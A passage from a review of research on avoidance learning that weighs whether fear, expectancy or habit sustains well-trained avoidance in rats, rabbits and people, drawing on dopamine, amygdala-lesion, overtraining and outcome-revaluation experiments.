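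The agreement with conditioned suppression is useful because the two measures have different weaknesses. Suppression depends on how much the rat wants food, whereas measuring corticosterone doesn't require the rat to give anything up. But corticosterone takes minutes to build up in the blood, so it reflects the whole session and can't be used to tell whether a rat was briefly afraid in the second before it crossed. Early sessions also contain more shocks, so a rat that is no longer being shocked should have less corticosterone even if it fears the signal as much as before. The apparatus, handling and noise are also more familiar by then, which may lower corticosterone further.

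### Dopamine at the warning signal

Dopamine measurements can follow events within a trial. They also bear on the suggestion that the signal eventually comes to promise something good.

*On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes experiments in which Erik Oleson and colleagues recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of rats. A light came on for two seconds and a lever slid into the box. If the rat pressed the lever in those two seconds, it avoided the shocks. Otherwise a series of shocks began, and pressing the lever ended them. In both cases, the press was followed by a tone and 20 seconds without shocks.

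The recordings began when the rats were avoiding the shock on about half the trials, so each rat both succeeded and failed within one session. On successful trials, dopamine rose when the light came on and the rat moved straight to the lever. On failed trials, dopamine release stopped when the light came on and the rat hesitated, apparently because it was freezing. The size of the dopamine response to the light predicted whether the rat would avoid the shock.

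To test how fear alone affects dopamine, the experimenters paired a tone with inescapable shock in other rats and played the tone by itself a day later. The rats froze and their dopamine release fell, as it had on the failed avoidance trials. Oleson and Joseph Cheer concluded that the signal at first evokes fear, which interferes with avoidance by making the rat freeze. With practice, they argued, the signal comes to predict safety instead and prompts the rat to act, much as a signal for food would.

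This reverses the role Mowrer gave to fear, because the rats showed signs of fear on the trials where they failed to respond in time. The task may partly explain the difference. A rat must approach the lever to press it, and freezing prevents that. Oleson and Cheer suggest that fear's interference with avoidance might be harder to detect in a shuttle box, where the rat doesn't have to direct its response at a particular object.

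The recordings compare successful and failed trials in half-trained rats, so they don't test whether one rat's reaction to the signal changes from fear to something like hope over weeks of training. Testing that would require recording from the same rats from their first shock until they hardly ever failed. Dopamine might also rise because the rat is about to move. The rats moved promptly on the trials where it rose and stayed still on the trials where it fell, so these experiments cannot easily show whether dopamine reflects what the signal predicts or what the rat is about to do.

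Dopamine also rose during the safety tone, by the same amount whether the rats had escaped the shock or avoided it. If the brain follows a simple prediction-error rule, this response should shrink as the warning light comes to predict safety, because the tone then adds no new information. Either the rats had not trained long enough for this change to finish, or the tone confirmed that they had done the right thing.

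Microdialysis, which samples brain chemicals over minutes, finds raised dopamine during both avoidance and fear conditioning. The opposite changes at the warning light appear only in measurements that take a fraction of a second.

### Was fear measured in the wrong place?

Most of the evidence that fear declines comes from rats that learned to avoid shock in a shuttle box and were then tested in a different box while pressing a lever for food. The McAllisters object that this kind of test leaves out fear of the shuttle box itself.

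The change of boxes would explain why the test gives low scores in general. But it does not by itself explain why rats trained to 27 avoidances score as less afraid than rats trained to nine, because both groups changed boxes. The objection works only if the change matters more after longer training. That could happen if rats with more training learn that the sound means danger only in the shuttle box, although the experimenters had given them no reason to make that distinction before the test.

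The change of box could also make fear look greater than it was during avoidance. On Lovibond's account, a rat in the shuttle box expects no shock because it can cross. At the lever it can't cross, so the signal should frighten it more. The suppression that remained after 27 avoidances might then reflect fear that arose because the rat could no longer protect itself, and the rat could have been quite calm while it was avoiding.

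A 2008 study of people by Lovibond and colleagues supports this reading. Volunteers learned to prevent a shock by pressing a button, while the researchers measured their skin conductance and asked how strongly they expected the shock. Both measures fell as the volunteers learned. When the signal came and the button was unavailable, they again expected a shock and their skin conductance was higher. A researcher who tested them only without the button would have overestimated their fear when they could press it.

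The best way to answer the objection is to measure fear in the avoidance box. Zielinski and Nikolaev came close to this by counting how often 30 rats in a two-way shuttle box crossed between trials, when no signal was on and crossing had no effect. The rats crossed least just after ending a trial by crossing, and more often as the interval went on. Over successive sessions, the period with few crossings after each trial grew longer. Zielinski and Nikolaev took this to mean that a state of safety was gradually developing.

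The warning signal also mattered. Rats trained with darkness as the signal crossed more between trials and settled for a shorter time than rats trained with a noise. The noise was easier to notice, so rats could be surer of when it was on and when it was off.

These results suggest that fear of the box, which the lever test cannot detect, also falls, at least for a while after each response. But counting crossings measures fear only indirectly. The rats may have learned that crossing between trials was wasted effort. But then they should have crossed less throughout the interval, whereas the quiet period began at the end of the trial and grew longer from there.

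### Could a little fear be enough?

A practiced response may need less fear to set it off than a new one. Clark Hull, whose theory dominated American psychology in the 1940s, proposed that the strength of a response depends on habit multiplied by drive, a motive such as hunger or fear. If fear falls to a quarter of its original level while practice makes the habit four times as strong, the product is unchanged and the response should be just as strong.

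This is a serious objection, and the experiments on the course of training cannot resolve it. They show that fear and avoidance do not rise and fall together, but not that a rat without fear would still avoid, because no group of rats has been shown to be without fear. In Hull's formula, zero fear gives zero response however strong the habit is, so the only decisive test is to remove the fear and see whether the rat still avoids.

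The objection creates a problem for two-factor theory. A faint fear might be enough to trigger a well-practiced jump, but relief from it would be an equally faint reward, and the theory relies on that reward to maintain the response over hundreds of jumps.

If leftover fear triggers avoidance, a given well-trained rat should respond sooner on trials when it is slightly more afraid. Oleson's rats showed the opposite pattern, but they were only half trained and may have been too frightened for the prediction to apply. Moderate fear could help a rat respond, while strong fear makes it freeze.

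### Does any single measure capture fear?

Defenders of two-factor theory can also reply, as Oxford University Press's textbook summary does, that fear is a central state. On that view, a rat that presses steadily during the warning signal shows only that fear no longer interrupts its pressing.

Each measure could decline for its own reason. Pressing might recover because the rat has become used to interruptions, corticosterone might fall because the rat has become used to being handled, and freezing might disappear because running has replaced it. But all three explanations would have to be true at once, and there is evidence against the first. Starr and Mineka's yoked rats had the same experience of the signal and the same practice at the lever as the masters, so familiarity should have helped both groups equally, but it did not.

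No experiment has taken several measures from the same overtrained rats. The hormone levels, suppression ratios and dopamine recordings come from different animals, in different apparatus, after different amounts of training. The results roughly agree, which is encouraging. If the signal left a rat's hormone levels, heart rate, posture and appetite all unchanged, it would be much harder to believe that the rat still had a hidden central fear.

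### Mineka's review and what came after

In *The role of fear in theories of avoidance learning, flooding, and extinction* (1979), Mineka reviewed the evidence available in the 1970s and concluded that fear and avoidance were too loosely connected for theories that make fear the immediate cause of avoidance. The two did not always change together, either during training, as the suppression experiments had found, or when experimenters tried to extinguish avoidance. Fear could still matter, since an animal might need it to learn the response and then depend on it less.

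That judgment has held up reasonably well, although for some time researchers did little to test it. The 2016 editorial *Avoidance* partly explains why. Robert Bolles had argued that many popular avoidance tasks drew on an animal's inborn defenses, such as running or freezing, so it was hard to say whether the animal was avoiding or merely showing fear. At the same time, new techniques for recording from neurons and studying molecules were better suited to simpler procedures. Neuroscientists studying fear turned to freezing and exaggerated startle, which they could produce without an avoidance response. They learned a great deal about fear, but mostly in animals that could not prevent the shock.

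Newer work adds causal evidence. One group bred mice that could not make dopamine normally, then restored it in chosen parts of the brain. According to *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*, the mice needed dopamine in both the amygdala and the striatum to learn avoidance, but only in the striatum to maintain it. This fits the idea that the brain's fear system matters more at first, but doesn't prove it, because an amygdala without dopamine may still partly function.

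In 2013, Oleson and Cheer could not say whether the dopamine response to the warning signal helped to produce avoidance or only accompanied it. In 2018, Wenzel, Oleson, Cheer and colleagues reported controlling rats' dopamine neurons with light. Activating the neurons improved avoidance, and silencing them impaired it. Activating them while a frightening signal was on also made the rats' freezing, a passive defensive behavior, extinguish faster.

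## Does avoidance survive when fear is removed?

A rat that has lost most of its fear may still avoid because of the fear that remains. To test whether avoidance needs fear, experimenters must remove the fear completely and then let the animal respond. Some use response prevention, which blocks the avoidance response until fear of the signal has extinguished. Others damage or silence the amygdala.

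Older animal studies of response prevention counted how many trials an animal took to stop avoiding once it could respond again, but did not report how often it responded at the start, as Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) point out in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*. Avoidance never stopped immediately, so it had presumably come back at first.

### Rats that returned to the platform

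In 2014, Christian Bravo-Rivera and colleagues at the University of Puerto Rico described a task that suits this question. A hungry rat presses a bar for sugar pellets. From time to time a 30-second tone sounds, and the floor delivers a shock during the tone's last two seconds. The rat can avoid the shock by stepping onto a small platform in the opposite corner, but it can't reach the bar from there, so it has to give up food to stay safe.

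Bravo-Rivera, Roman-Ortiz and colleagues (2015), in *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, trained rats on this task for ten days, with nine tones a day. They then turned off the shock for 23 of the rats and left the platform in place. During the first day without shock, the rats' time on the platform fell from 66 to 10 percent of the tone, a much faster decline than in Solomon's dogs. At a test two days later, the average was 24 percent, but seven rats still spent more than 40 percent of the tone there. Those seven might still have been afraid, since the group as a whole froze for 26 percent of the tone.

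Another 24 rats went through extinction with the platform gone. They heard 15 tones a day without shock until the tone only mildly disturbed their bar pressing at the start of a session. The experimenters dropped two rats that never reached this point, and the other 22 took three to five days. When the platform returned the day after this more thorough extinction, the rats froze for only 7 percent of the tone, much less than the first group, but spent 24 percent of it on the platform, the same as the first group. Six of them spent more than 40 percent of the tone there.

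The average time on the platform is weaker evidence of avoidance than it looks, because the platform covered about a quarter of the floor and a rat wandering at random would have spent about as long on it. Hungry rats have a reason to stay near the bar, so the average may still reflect some avoidance, but the case for avoidance without fear rests mainly on those six animals.

The rats' fear may not have gone completely. Bravo-Rivera and colleagues scored suppression of pressing as (A − B)/(A + B), where A is the rate of pressing before the tone and B the rate during it. Suppression fell from 80 to 24 percent. At 24 percent, a rat that pressed 62 times before the tone would press 38 times in an equal period during it. On the more common scale, where 0.50 means no fear, the rats went from 0.10 to 0.38.

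The experimenters also measured c-Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in 16 rats from the first group and 12 from the second. In the first group, the rats that avoided most had more activity in the basal amygdala and less in the infralimbic cortex, a region that helps extinguish fear. In the second group, neither region's activity was reliably related to avoidance. In both groups, more avoidance was associated with more activity in the prelimbic cortex and the ventral striatum.

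This is some evidence that the second group's avoidance did not depend on fear, but 12 rats are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. One part of the central amygdala, which helps produce freezing, still tended to be more active in the rats that avoided more (r = 0.55), although Bravo-Rivera and colleagues did not consider this correlation reliable.

The fear and expectancy views correctly predict the behavior of the 16 rats that largely stayed off the platform. Under the simple actor-critic model, ten days of practice should have left nearly every rat with a strong tendency to step onto the platform when the tone sounded, regardless of its fear. A defender of the habit view could reply that these rats had learned a competing habit, since they had heard 45 to 75 tones with no platform to go to and had earned sugar by pressing during many of them.

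The six persistent rats fit the habit view better. They are a problem for two-factor theory unless a little fear is enough to sustain avoidance. Expectancy theory could still explain them, even though they had learned that staying on the floor during the tone was safe. They had learned this only while the platform was missing, and when it returned, they may have expected shocks again because it had been there when they were shocked before.

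### People who clicked again

Vervliet and Indekeu ran two similar experiments with 20 people in each. Participants looked at a picture of an office with a desk lamp that turned blue or yellow for nine seconds. The experimenters told them that blue meant a shock was coming and yellow meant no shock. Each person had chosen a shock strength that was uncomfortable but not painful.

After two trials that paired the blue lamp with a shock, participants completed eight trials with each color in which a red button appeared on the screen for two seconds. Clicking it canceled the shock. In the first experiment, the button then disappeared, and the lamp turned each color eight or twelve more times without shocks. In the second, the button stayed on the screen, but participants read instructions not to click it. Finally, participants could click the button again for four trials with each color, still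 without shocks.

In both experiments, participants resumed clicking, less often than in training but still on a larger share of blue trials than yellow ones. The decline was greater in the second experiment, in which the button had stayed in view. These participants had seen the blue lamp and the button together without clicking or being shocked, which may have made it easier for them to believe that they no longer needed to click.

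Participants' fear had not fully extinguished, so the results do not establish that people avoid without fear. Over the last four extinction trials, participants still rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one and still sweated more when it came on. Extending extinction from eight trials to twelve made no clear difference. Vervliet and Indekeu acknowledge that the remaining fear may have been enough to bring the clicking back.

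The fear measures also came too late in the trial to show why people clicked. Participants could not rate the danger until two seconds after the button disappeared, and the skin measurements came from the last four seconds the lamp was on. By then, a person who had just clicked had good reason to feel safe, so low ratings at the final test are weak evidence of how dangerous the lamp seemed when people chose whether to click.

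A click is also a weak test of motive because it takes almost no effort. Nobody had told the participants that the shocks were over. Someone who counted only the blue-lamp trials without a click would have seen shocks on the first two and none on the next twelve. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of shocks and two to the number of trials. This puts the chance of a shock on the next such trial at 3/16, or about 19 percent, which is reason enough to click. Some participants had also clicked for the yellow lamp, which the experimenters had told them was safe, and the more anxious people did so more often.

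The rats' choice is more informative because they gave up food to stand on the platform. A comparable test in people would require money or a few seconds of hard work for each click, and would show whether clicking still returned after extinction.

### Why fear comes back when the response is blocked

Danger ratings for the blue lamp fell steadily while participants were clicking the button. On the first trial without the button, the ratings jumped back to about where they had been before anyone could click, and skin conductance rose too. In the second experiment, participants could still see the button but had agreed not to use it, and their ratings went most of the way back.

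Anxiety conservation doesn't explain this well, because it relies on the response cutting the signal short, and clicking did not turn off the lamp. Participants saw the lamp for the full nine seconds on every trial, yet after eight full exposures without shock they were apparently no more convinced that it was safe. The platform task is similar, since the tone lasts 30 seconds wherever the rat stands. After 90 tones the rats were avoiding well and freezing little, but the tone strongly suppressed their pressing once the platform was removed.

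Both Lovibond's expectancy account and the Rescorla-Wagner model predict the return of fear, which Lovibond and colleagues had already seen in their 2008 study. Mowrer's original account is harder to defend, because a person can't escape the lamp with a click that leaves it on. A defender could say the relief comes from knowing that the shock is off, but this is close to saying that the person expects to be safe.

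Vervliet and Indekeu then once more removed the ability to click, for four more trials with each color. Danger ratings for the blue lamp rose above their level at the end of extinction, although four more blue trials had passed without a shock. In the second experiment, the ratings did not clearly jump among people who had gone through the longer extinction. Skin conductance for the blue lamp did not rise in the same way in either experiment, so the belief about danger may have returned more than the bodily reaction did.

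One explanation is that extinction taught people only that the blue lamp was safe when they couldn't click. Once they could click again, they may have seen the situation as new, or as a return to the old one. Vervliet and Indekeu offer another possible explanation, that a means of protection can itself become a sign of danger because people have only needed it when a threat was near.

Either explanation could apply to the six rats. They froze very little when the platform came back, but a rat that can step to safety has less reason to freeze. Removing the platform straight after the test would show whether they had started to expect the shock again.

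### Eight days of training and twenty

If avoidance becomes a habit with practice, extra training should make it less dependent on fear. The same laboratory tested extra training in *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020). It trained 38 rats on the platform task for 8 days (72 tones) and 40 rats for 20 days (180 tones).

At the end of training, both groups spent about 89 percent of the tone on the platform and froze for about 35 percent of it. They had also received similar numbers of shocks, an average of 18 in the shorter training and 21 in the longer. The additional 108 tones had not reduced freezing, whereas suppression had declined in Kamin's rats. But freezing may be a poor measure of fear when rats have a platform to freeze on.

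The experimenters then blocked the rats from the platform with a barrier and played 15 tones a day for four days without shock. At first both groups froze equally. The freezing faded in the rats with 8 days of training but lasted much longer in those with 20. The overtrained rats also pressed less for food, even between tones, as if the whole situation had become threatening.

After the barrier was removed, 75 percent of the overtrained rats spent at least 70 percent of the tone on the platform, compared with 37 percent of the others. This fits the habit view's prediction that more training makes avoidance more persistent. But the overtrained rats had also kept more of their fear through extinction, which counts against the idea that avoidance persists without fear after long training. Both groups froze about the same amount during the test, perhaps because the platform was available again.

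A further experiment strengthens the link with fear. Overtrained rats that had ten days of extinction behind the barrier instead of four stopped freezing, and only 37 percent of them kept avoiding, about the same as the 38 percent among newly trained rats with eight days of training and four of extinction. Overtraining seems to have made avoidance more persistent by making fear harder to extinguish, and the extra persistence disappeared when the fear was extinguished. The rats that kept avoiding may have had fear that the freezing score missed, or they may have had some other reason to avoid.

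Follow-up tests on some of the persistent rats gave mixed evidence about whether their avoidance was a habit. An hour after the first test, the experimenters played another tone, in some cases with the barrier standing in a corner where it blocked nothing. The overtrained rats spent 70 percent of the tone on the platform when the barrier was absent, but 29 percent when it was present. The barrier had been present only when no shocks came, so the rats may have taken it as a sign of safety. An automatic response to the tone should not depend on such a sign, although any change in the scene can disrupt a habit.

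The next day the experimenters removed both the barrier and the platform. Five overtrained rats spent 85 percent of the tone in the corner where the platform had been, compared with 39 percent for eight rats from the other group. The bare floor offered no protection, so this looks much more like habit. But the rats may have gone there because they remembered the corner as safe, and five rats is a very small sample.

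Reviewers have not agreed on what to conclude from the study. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, cite it as evidence that overtraining biases rats toward habitual avoidance. The experimenters preferred an explanation based on fear and goal-directed control because the overtrained rats had extinguished poorly. They allowed that the avoidance might have been habitual during training and become goal-directed again when the barrier changed the situation. That would fit the data, but the habit would then be hard to detect, since any attempt to extinguish the fear could restore goal-directed control.

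### Avoidance without an amygdala

It is hard to tell how much fear remains after extinction, so some researchers have targeted the amygdala directly. Its lateral nucleus is important for learning and storing the connection between a signal and a shock. The basal nucleus seems to matter more for active responses such as crossing a shuttle box, and the central nucleus for reactions such as freezing. If relief from fear maintains avoidance, disabling the lateral and basal nuclei should end it at any stage of training.

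Poremba and Gabriel (1999), in *Amygdala neurons mediate acquisition but not maintenance of instrumental avoidance behavior*, tested this in rabbits. They used muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, to target the basolateral amygdala at different stages of training. Rabbits given the drug from the start did not learn to avoid, and when they trained again after it had worn off, they learned no faster than beginners. But rabbits that had already mastered the response performed it normally with the amygdala silenced.

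A later experiment complicates the early part of this result. In *Effects of Conditioning During Amygdalar Inactivation on Training-Induced Neuronal Plasticity*, Talk, Kashef and Gabriel (2004) also found that rabbits did not learn to avoid while muscimol inactivated the amygdala, but these rabbits learned faster afterward. Other parts of the brain must have learned something useful during the inactivation.

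The rabbits' movements may also not have been avoidance. The rabbits stood in a running wheel and heard two tones, only one of which preceded a shock. They could cancel the shock with a step or hop that turned the wheel by two degrees. *Retrosplenial cortex and aversive conditioning* notes that this movement could be a reflex to the tone instead of a response the rabbits made because it prevented the shock. If it was a reflex, the experiment shows that one conditioned reaction to the tone can survive without the amygdala, and fear of the tone might survive in the same way.

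In rats, whether avoidance survives the loss of fear depends heavily on how long they have trained. *The role of amygdala nuclei...* (Choi, Cain and LeDoux, 2010) reports that damage to the lateral and basal nuclei impaired shuttle-box avoidance even after the rats' performance had leveled off. Bravo-Rivera and colleagues (2014) similarly found that silencing the basal amygdala reduced avoidance in the platform task. Avoidance can therefore still depend on the amygdala after performance has leveled off.

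With more training, avoidance does seem to survive damage to the amygdala. *Performance of well-trained sidman active avoidance in rats is amygdala-independent* (Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain, 2008), a conference report, describes rats that had 15 daily sessions in which crossing once every 30 seconds prevented all shocks. Damage to the lateral, basal or central nucleus did not affect the rats that had been avoiding well. In a companion report, *Acquisition of sidman active avoidance in rats*, Lazaro-Munoz and colleagues (2009) found that learning the response required the lateral and basal nuclei.

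In another conference report, *The transition to amygdala-independent defensive behavior*, Klein, Moscarello and colleagues (2012) traced the change within one task. They trained rats to avoid a signaled shock and damaged the lateral amygdala after 5, 10, 15 or 20 daily sessions. The damage severely impaired avoidance after 5 or 10 sessions, moderately impaired it after 15, and had no effect after 20.

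Rats whose amygdala was damaged after only five training sessions lost the avoidance response but recovered it with retraining, whereas rats with the same damage before any training never learn it. Five sessions with a working amygdala had apparently prepared other brain regions to take over. This resembles the actor-critic account and fits the finding that the dopamine-deficient mice needed dopamine in the amygdala only for learning.

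The late results are difficult for two-factor theory to explain. A defender can argue that well-practiced rats were still afraid and that another brain region was now producing the fear. Testing this would require measuring fear in the same damaged rats while they went on avoiding. The results are less difficult for expectancy theory, because it doesn't require the amygdala to store what a rat expects to happen if it stays put. Klein and colleagues favored the habit view and thought the response had become automatic. But a response that no longer depends on the amygdala may still depend on its outcome, and only a test that changes the outcome's value can show whether it does.

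### Practice or the passage of time

A rat given 20 daily sessions has had more practice than a rat given five, but 15 more days have also passed since its first shock. Either difference could explain why its avoidance no longer depends on the amygdala.

Poremba and Gabriel found that in rabbits, a period without any training was enough to reduce the amygdala's role in the avoidance response. This does not fit well with the habit view, which relies on repetition. It suggests that the brain gradually stores the memory elsewhere, as it does with many memories. If so, the memory that the tone predicts shock may move along with the response, and the rabbit could be as frightened as before. When Klein and colleagues reported their results, they were still trying to separate the effects of practice and time in rats.

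The same uncertainty affects the comparison of 8 and 20 days of platform training, because the overtrained rats also began extinction 12 days later. Testing a group that trained for 8 days and then waited in their cages for 12 would show whether the extra training made the overtrained rats' fear so resistant to extinction.

### When less fear means more avoidance

Removing fear sometimes improves avoidance. In an experiment by Lazaro-Munoz and colleagues, about a fifth of the rats still seemed not to have learned the avoidance response after ten sessions. The experimenters damaged the central amygdala in these rats, expecting that less freezing would let them start learning. But the rats performed as well as fully trained animals in their first session afterward, because they had already learned the response and freezing had kept them from making it.

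A milder way to make the threat less urgent has a similar effect. In *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats*, Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020) gave different groups a warning that began 15, 60 or 240 seconds before the shock. Only in the four-minute group did every rat avoid every shock from the third session on. Well-trained rats usually crossed within 15 seconds of the signal, so they were not simply wandering across in the extra time. Yoked partners crossed far less often. Making the shock less certain did not help. Rats that were shocked on only a quarter of the trials in which they failed to cross avoided less than the others, possibly because a missing shock is less of a relief to an animal that does not fully expect one.

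These findings are hard to reconcile with theories in which more fear always means more avoidance, but they fit better with a version in which fear drives avoidance up to a point, beyond which freezing interferes. A frightening signal can still strengthen avoidance in trained rats. In *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, 13 rats learned over 15 days to avoid unsignaled shocks by shuttling, and then shuttled more when they heard a signal they had separately learned to fear. Silencing the central amygdala with a drug abolished this increase. Since Lazaro-Munoz and colleagues found that rats with about as much training avoid normally without a central amygdala, fear may be able to strengthen a practiced response that no longer depends on fear. However, the drug also changed how often the rats shuttled when no signal was playing, so it may have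 done more than block the effect of fear.

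## Does well-trained avoidance stop when the threat no longer matters?

A parent who shuts the stair gate every evening is seldom frightened while doing it, but the lack of fear doesn't make it a habit. The gate still prevents a fall, and a parent who shuts it for that reason will stop once the child can manage the stairs. A parent who still shuts it after the child has grown up is acting out of habit. Measuring the two parents' fear when their children were small would not have shown which one would keep shutting the gate.

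In the overtraining experiments, a rat that crosses the shuttle box without fear may be acting out of habit, or it may expect a shock if it stays, as Seligman and Johnston proposed. Researchers can distinguish these explanations through outcome revaluation, which changes how good or bad the outcome is before testing the response.

### Revaluing an outcome that never comes

When a rat presses a lever for food, an experimenter can make the food unattractive and see whether the rat keeps pressing. Avoidance is harder to test because a successful response produces no obvious outcome. Sears, Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance*, point out that if the absence of shock is the reward, researchers have no clear way to devalue that absence and confirm that they have. Experimenters have therefore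 changed the value of the shock, so that there is less to avoid, or the value of a safety signal that follows the response.

The animal must not be able to respond during the revaluation, or it could learn something new about the response. The test should omit both the shock and the safety signal, since experiencing either could change the response during the test. The first few test trials are the most informative, because an animal may respond less on later trials just from learning that the shocks have stopped. Sears and colleagues object that earlier shock-devaluation experiments did not show a decline in responding from the start of the test.

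The change in value also has to be large enough to alter the behavior of a rat that weighs the outcomes. Suppose a shock is worth −10 to a rat and the effort of crossing is worth −1. If the experimenter makes the shock half as bad, a rat that weighs the outcomes should still cross every time, because avoiding a loss of 5 is worth an effort of 1. Its persistence would look like habit even though it was still weighing the outcomes.

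A decline in responding can also be misleading. If the shock becomes milder, the warning signal should become less frightening, so even an animal that responds only to escape its fear should respond less. A decline after outcome revaluation can therefore show that avoidance is not purely habitual, but not that the animal knows what its response prevents.

### Avoiding heat in the cold

An early experiment used heat, which is unpleasant for a warm rat but may be welcome to a cold one. Hendersen and Graham, in *Avoidance of heat by rats* (1979), trained rats to avoid heat in warm surroundings and later tested them in the cold with the heat turned off. Testing in the cold made avoidance fade faster only in rats that had already felt the heat while they were cold.

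The rats apparently had to learn from experience that heat is less unpleasant in the cold, and they used this knowledge when deciding whether to respond. The need for that experience rules out a simpler explanation, that the cold made the rats sluggish or made the apparatus seem unfamiliar, since this should have affected all the rats tested in the cold. But the result does not rule out a change in fear, because a rat that had come to like the heat had less reason to be afraid of it.

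### Shock under morphine

Fernando and colleagues ran two studies of rats that pressed a lever to avoid shock, and their conclusions depended on which outcome they revalued. In both studies, shocks came at unpredictable times without a warning signal, and each press that prevented them also produced a safety signal. In the study of safety signals, the rats took about a month to reach the final stage of training.

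In the other study, the experimenters removed the lever and shocked the rats while they were on morphine, which reduces pain. They later gave the lever back, with no morphine or shocks. The rats pressed it less than they otherwise would have, which suggests that their avoidance still depended on how bad they thought the shock was. Pairing the shock with amphetamine, or with an opioid infused directly into the brain, had a similar effect.

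This result counts against the simple actor-critic model and against the idea that long practice turns avoidance entirely into habit. But it is weaker evidence that the rats pressed to prevent the shock. Fernando and colleagues also found that rats pressed less when their schedule allowed a longer average time before the next shock, and attributed this to weaker fear of the box. Shocks under morphine could also have reduced pressing by weakening that fear. Fernando and colleagues cautiously conclude that avoidance may be goal-directed in the sense that it draws on some knowledge of how pressing and shock are related.

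### A more valuable safety signal

In the second study, the experimenters tried to make the safety signal more valuable by playing it to rats under morphine, which increases the pleasure rats take in sweet foods. A comparison group received morphine and heard the signal in separate sessions. All 17 rats later returned to the lever without the drug, and each press produced the signal. The rats that had heard it under morphine pressed more than the others. Amphetamine had no such effect in another 16 rats.

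Each press produced the signal, so the rats may have been pressing to get it, or each presentation may have strengthened a habit of pressing. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters repeated the procedure with 14 rats but withheld the signal for the first ten minutes of the test. If the rats were pressing to get a signal they now valued more, the morphine group should have pressed more from the start.

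The two groups pressed at about the same rate while the signal was absent. When pressing produced the signal again, the morphine group pressed more. This later difference shows that the revaluation had worked, so while the signal was absent, the rats were apparently not using its new value to decide whether to press, and their pressing was a habit with respect to the safety signal.

This conclusion rests on finding no difference between two very small groups, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in the first ten minutes. Fernando and colleagues also suggest that the long training may have produced the habit and that rats with less training might have been sensitive to the signal's value.

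### Two systems behind one response

In a 2023 bioRxiv preprint, Omar Perez and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to combine the two results. On their account, a goal-directed system and a habit system contribute to avoidance at the same time. The goal-directed system learns that shocks become less frequent when the rat responds more, and how strongly it contributes depends on how bad the shock is. The habit system gains strength when a safety signal follows the response.

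Suppose a rat presses ten times a minute, with six presses due to the goal-directed system and four to habit. If the shock becomes half as bad, the goal-directed contribution falls to three and the rat presses seven times a minute. If the safety signal becomes more valuable instead, the rat still presses ten times a minute at first, because neither contribution has changed. The habit grows stronger only when the signal starts to follow presses again.

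This explains why a rat can be sensitive to the value of the shock but not to the value of the safety signal. It also means that calling a response either a habit or a goal-directed action may be too simple. If revaluation reduces pressing from ten to seven times a minute, the drop is evidence of goal-directed action and the remaining presses are evidence of habit.

The account may also help explain why Fernando's rats remained sensitive to the shock after so much training. On their variable schedule, a rat that waited too long could still be shocked. Unlike Solomon's dogs, it could therefore keep learning that its response affected whether it was shocked.

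### Turning the safety signal into a threat

Sears and colleagues directly tested the suggestion about training. Their rats heard a noise in a shuttle box and had 15 seconds to cross to the other side. Crossing stopped the noise, prevented a shock and produced a five-second tone, which became a safety signal. One group trained for 5 days (150 trials) and another for 20 days (600 trials).

The experimenters then moved the rats to a different chamber, where they paired the tone with shock 40 times for some of the rats. The comparison rats received the same number of tones and shocks, but separately, so the tone remained a sign of safety. Back in the shuttle box, all the rats heard the warning noise 15 times, with no tones or shocks, and crossing no longer stopped the noise.

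Among male rats trained for 5 days, those for which the tone had become a threat crossed much less than the comparison rats. They were also slower and froze more. The difference was clearest at the start of the test, before the rats had much chance to learn that crossing no longer produced the tone. In males trained for 20 days, the same treatment made the tone frightening but did not affect avoidance.

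Pairing the tone with shock is unlikely to have reduced avoidance simply by making the rats too frightened to cross. Another group had also trained for 5 days, but their safety signal was a brief period of darkness. The experimenters then paired the tone, which was new to these rats, with shock. The rats became even more afraid of the tone than the first group had, yet they continued to avoid normally. The first group avoided less because the signal that crossing had produced was now associated with shock.

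This is the clearest evidence that avoidance can begin as a goal-directed action and become a habit with training. It also complicates the combined account, because the newly trained rats' avoidance depended on the safety signal's current value even when the signal was absent. A theory in which safety signals only strengthen habits would not predict this.

The experiment did not make the original threat less important, however. The noise still predicted a shock as unpleasant as before, and the experimenters instead made the result of avoiding it bad. Sears and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments in which the shock became milder may have reduced avoidance indirectly, because a safety signal is worth less when the shock it rules out is mild. That explanation does not easily fit Fernando's rats, which pressed less after shocks under morphine even though rats trained on the same schedule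 had ignored a change in the safety signal's value. To compare directly, researchers could train rats for 5 or 20 days and then make the shock milder. Sears and colleagues report that no earlier study had shown that overtraining removes the effect of devaluing the shock.

As in the amygdala experiments, the groups differed in how long they had been training as well as in how much they had practiced. The rats trained five days a week, so those with 20 sessions had been using the shuttle box for about three weeks longer than those with 5.

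### Why the female rats seemed not to care

Female rats learned to avoid as well as males, but pairing the tone with shock did not reduce their avoidance after either 5 or 20 days of training. Additional tests suggested that this was because the females feared the tone only in the chamber where it had preceded shock, not because they had formed habits much sooner than males. After 20 days of training, they froze for 53 percent of the tone in that chamber, but for only 5 percent in the shuttle box.

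The females therefore had no reason to avoid less in the shuttle box, where the tone still seemed safe to them. Sears and colleagues tried pairing the tone with shock in the shuttle box itself, but this did not produce a usable test. In one version, avoidance collapsed in all the rats, including those for which the tone had remained a safety signal. Avoidance that persists after an ineffective revaluation can easily be mistaken for a habit. Without the test of freezing, the females' persistence after 5 days would have looked like strong evidence of one.

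Another method keeps the signal's value the same but changes how much safety depends on the response. Rats crossed the box to prevent shocks that otherwise came every five seconds. Each crossing brought a short tone and 30 seconds of safety. After the rats had learned this, some began to receive the tone and extra safe time without crossing, with a one-in-three chance every five seconds during each safe period.

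Males given free safety crossed about half as often as males that were not, and females given it also crossed less. A second laboratory found the same result in females. This suggests that both sexes adjust their avoidance to what it achieves. But the rats given free safety also heard the safety tone more often, and the tone could have reduced crossing by reducing fear, as Fernando's signal did. Sears and colleagues have not shown that overtrained rats ignore free safety, so this experiment does not show whether they would have formed a habit.

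### Two regions of the dorsal striatum

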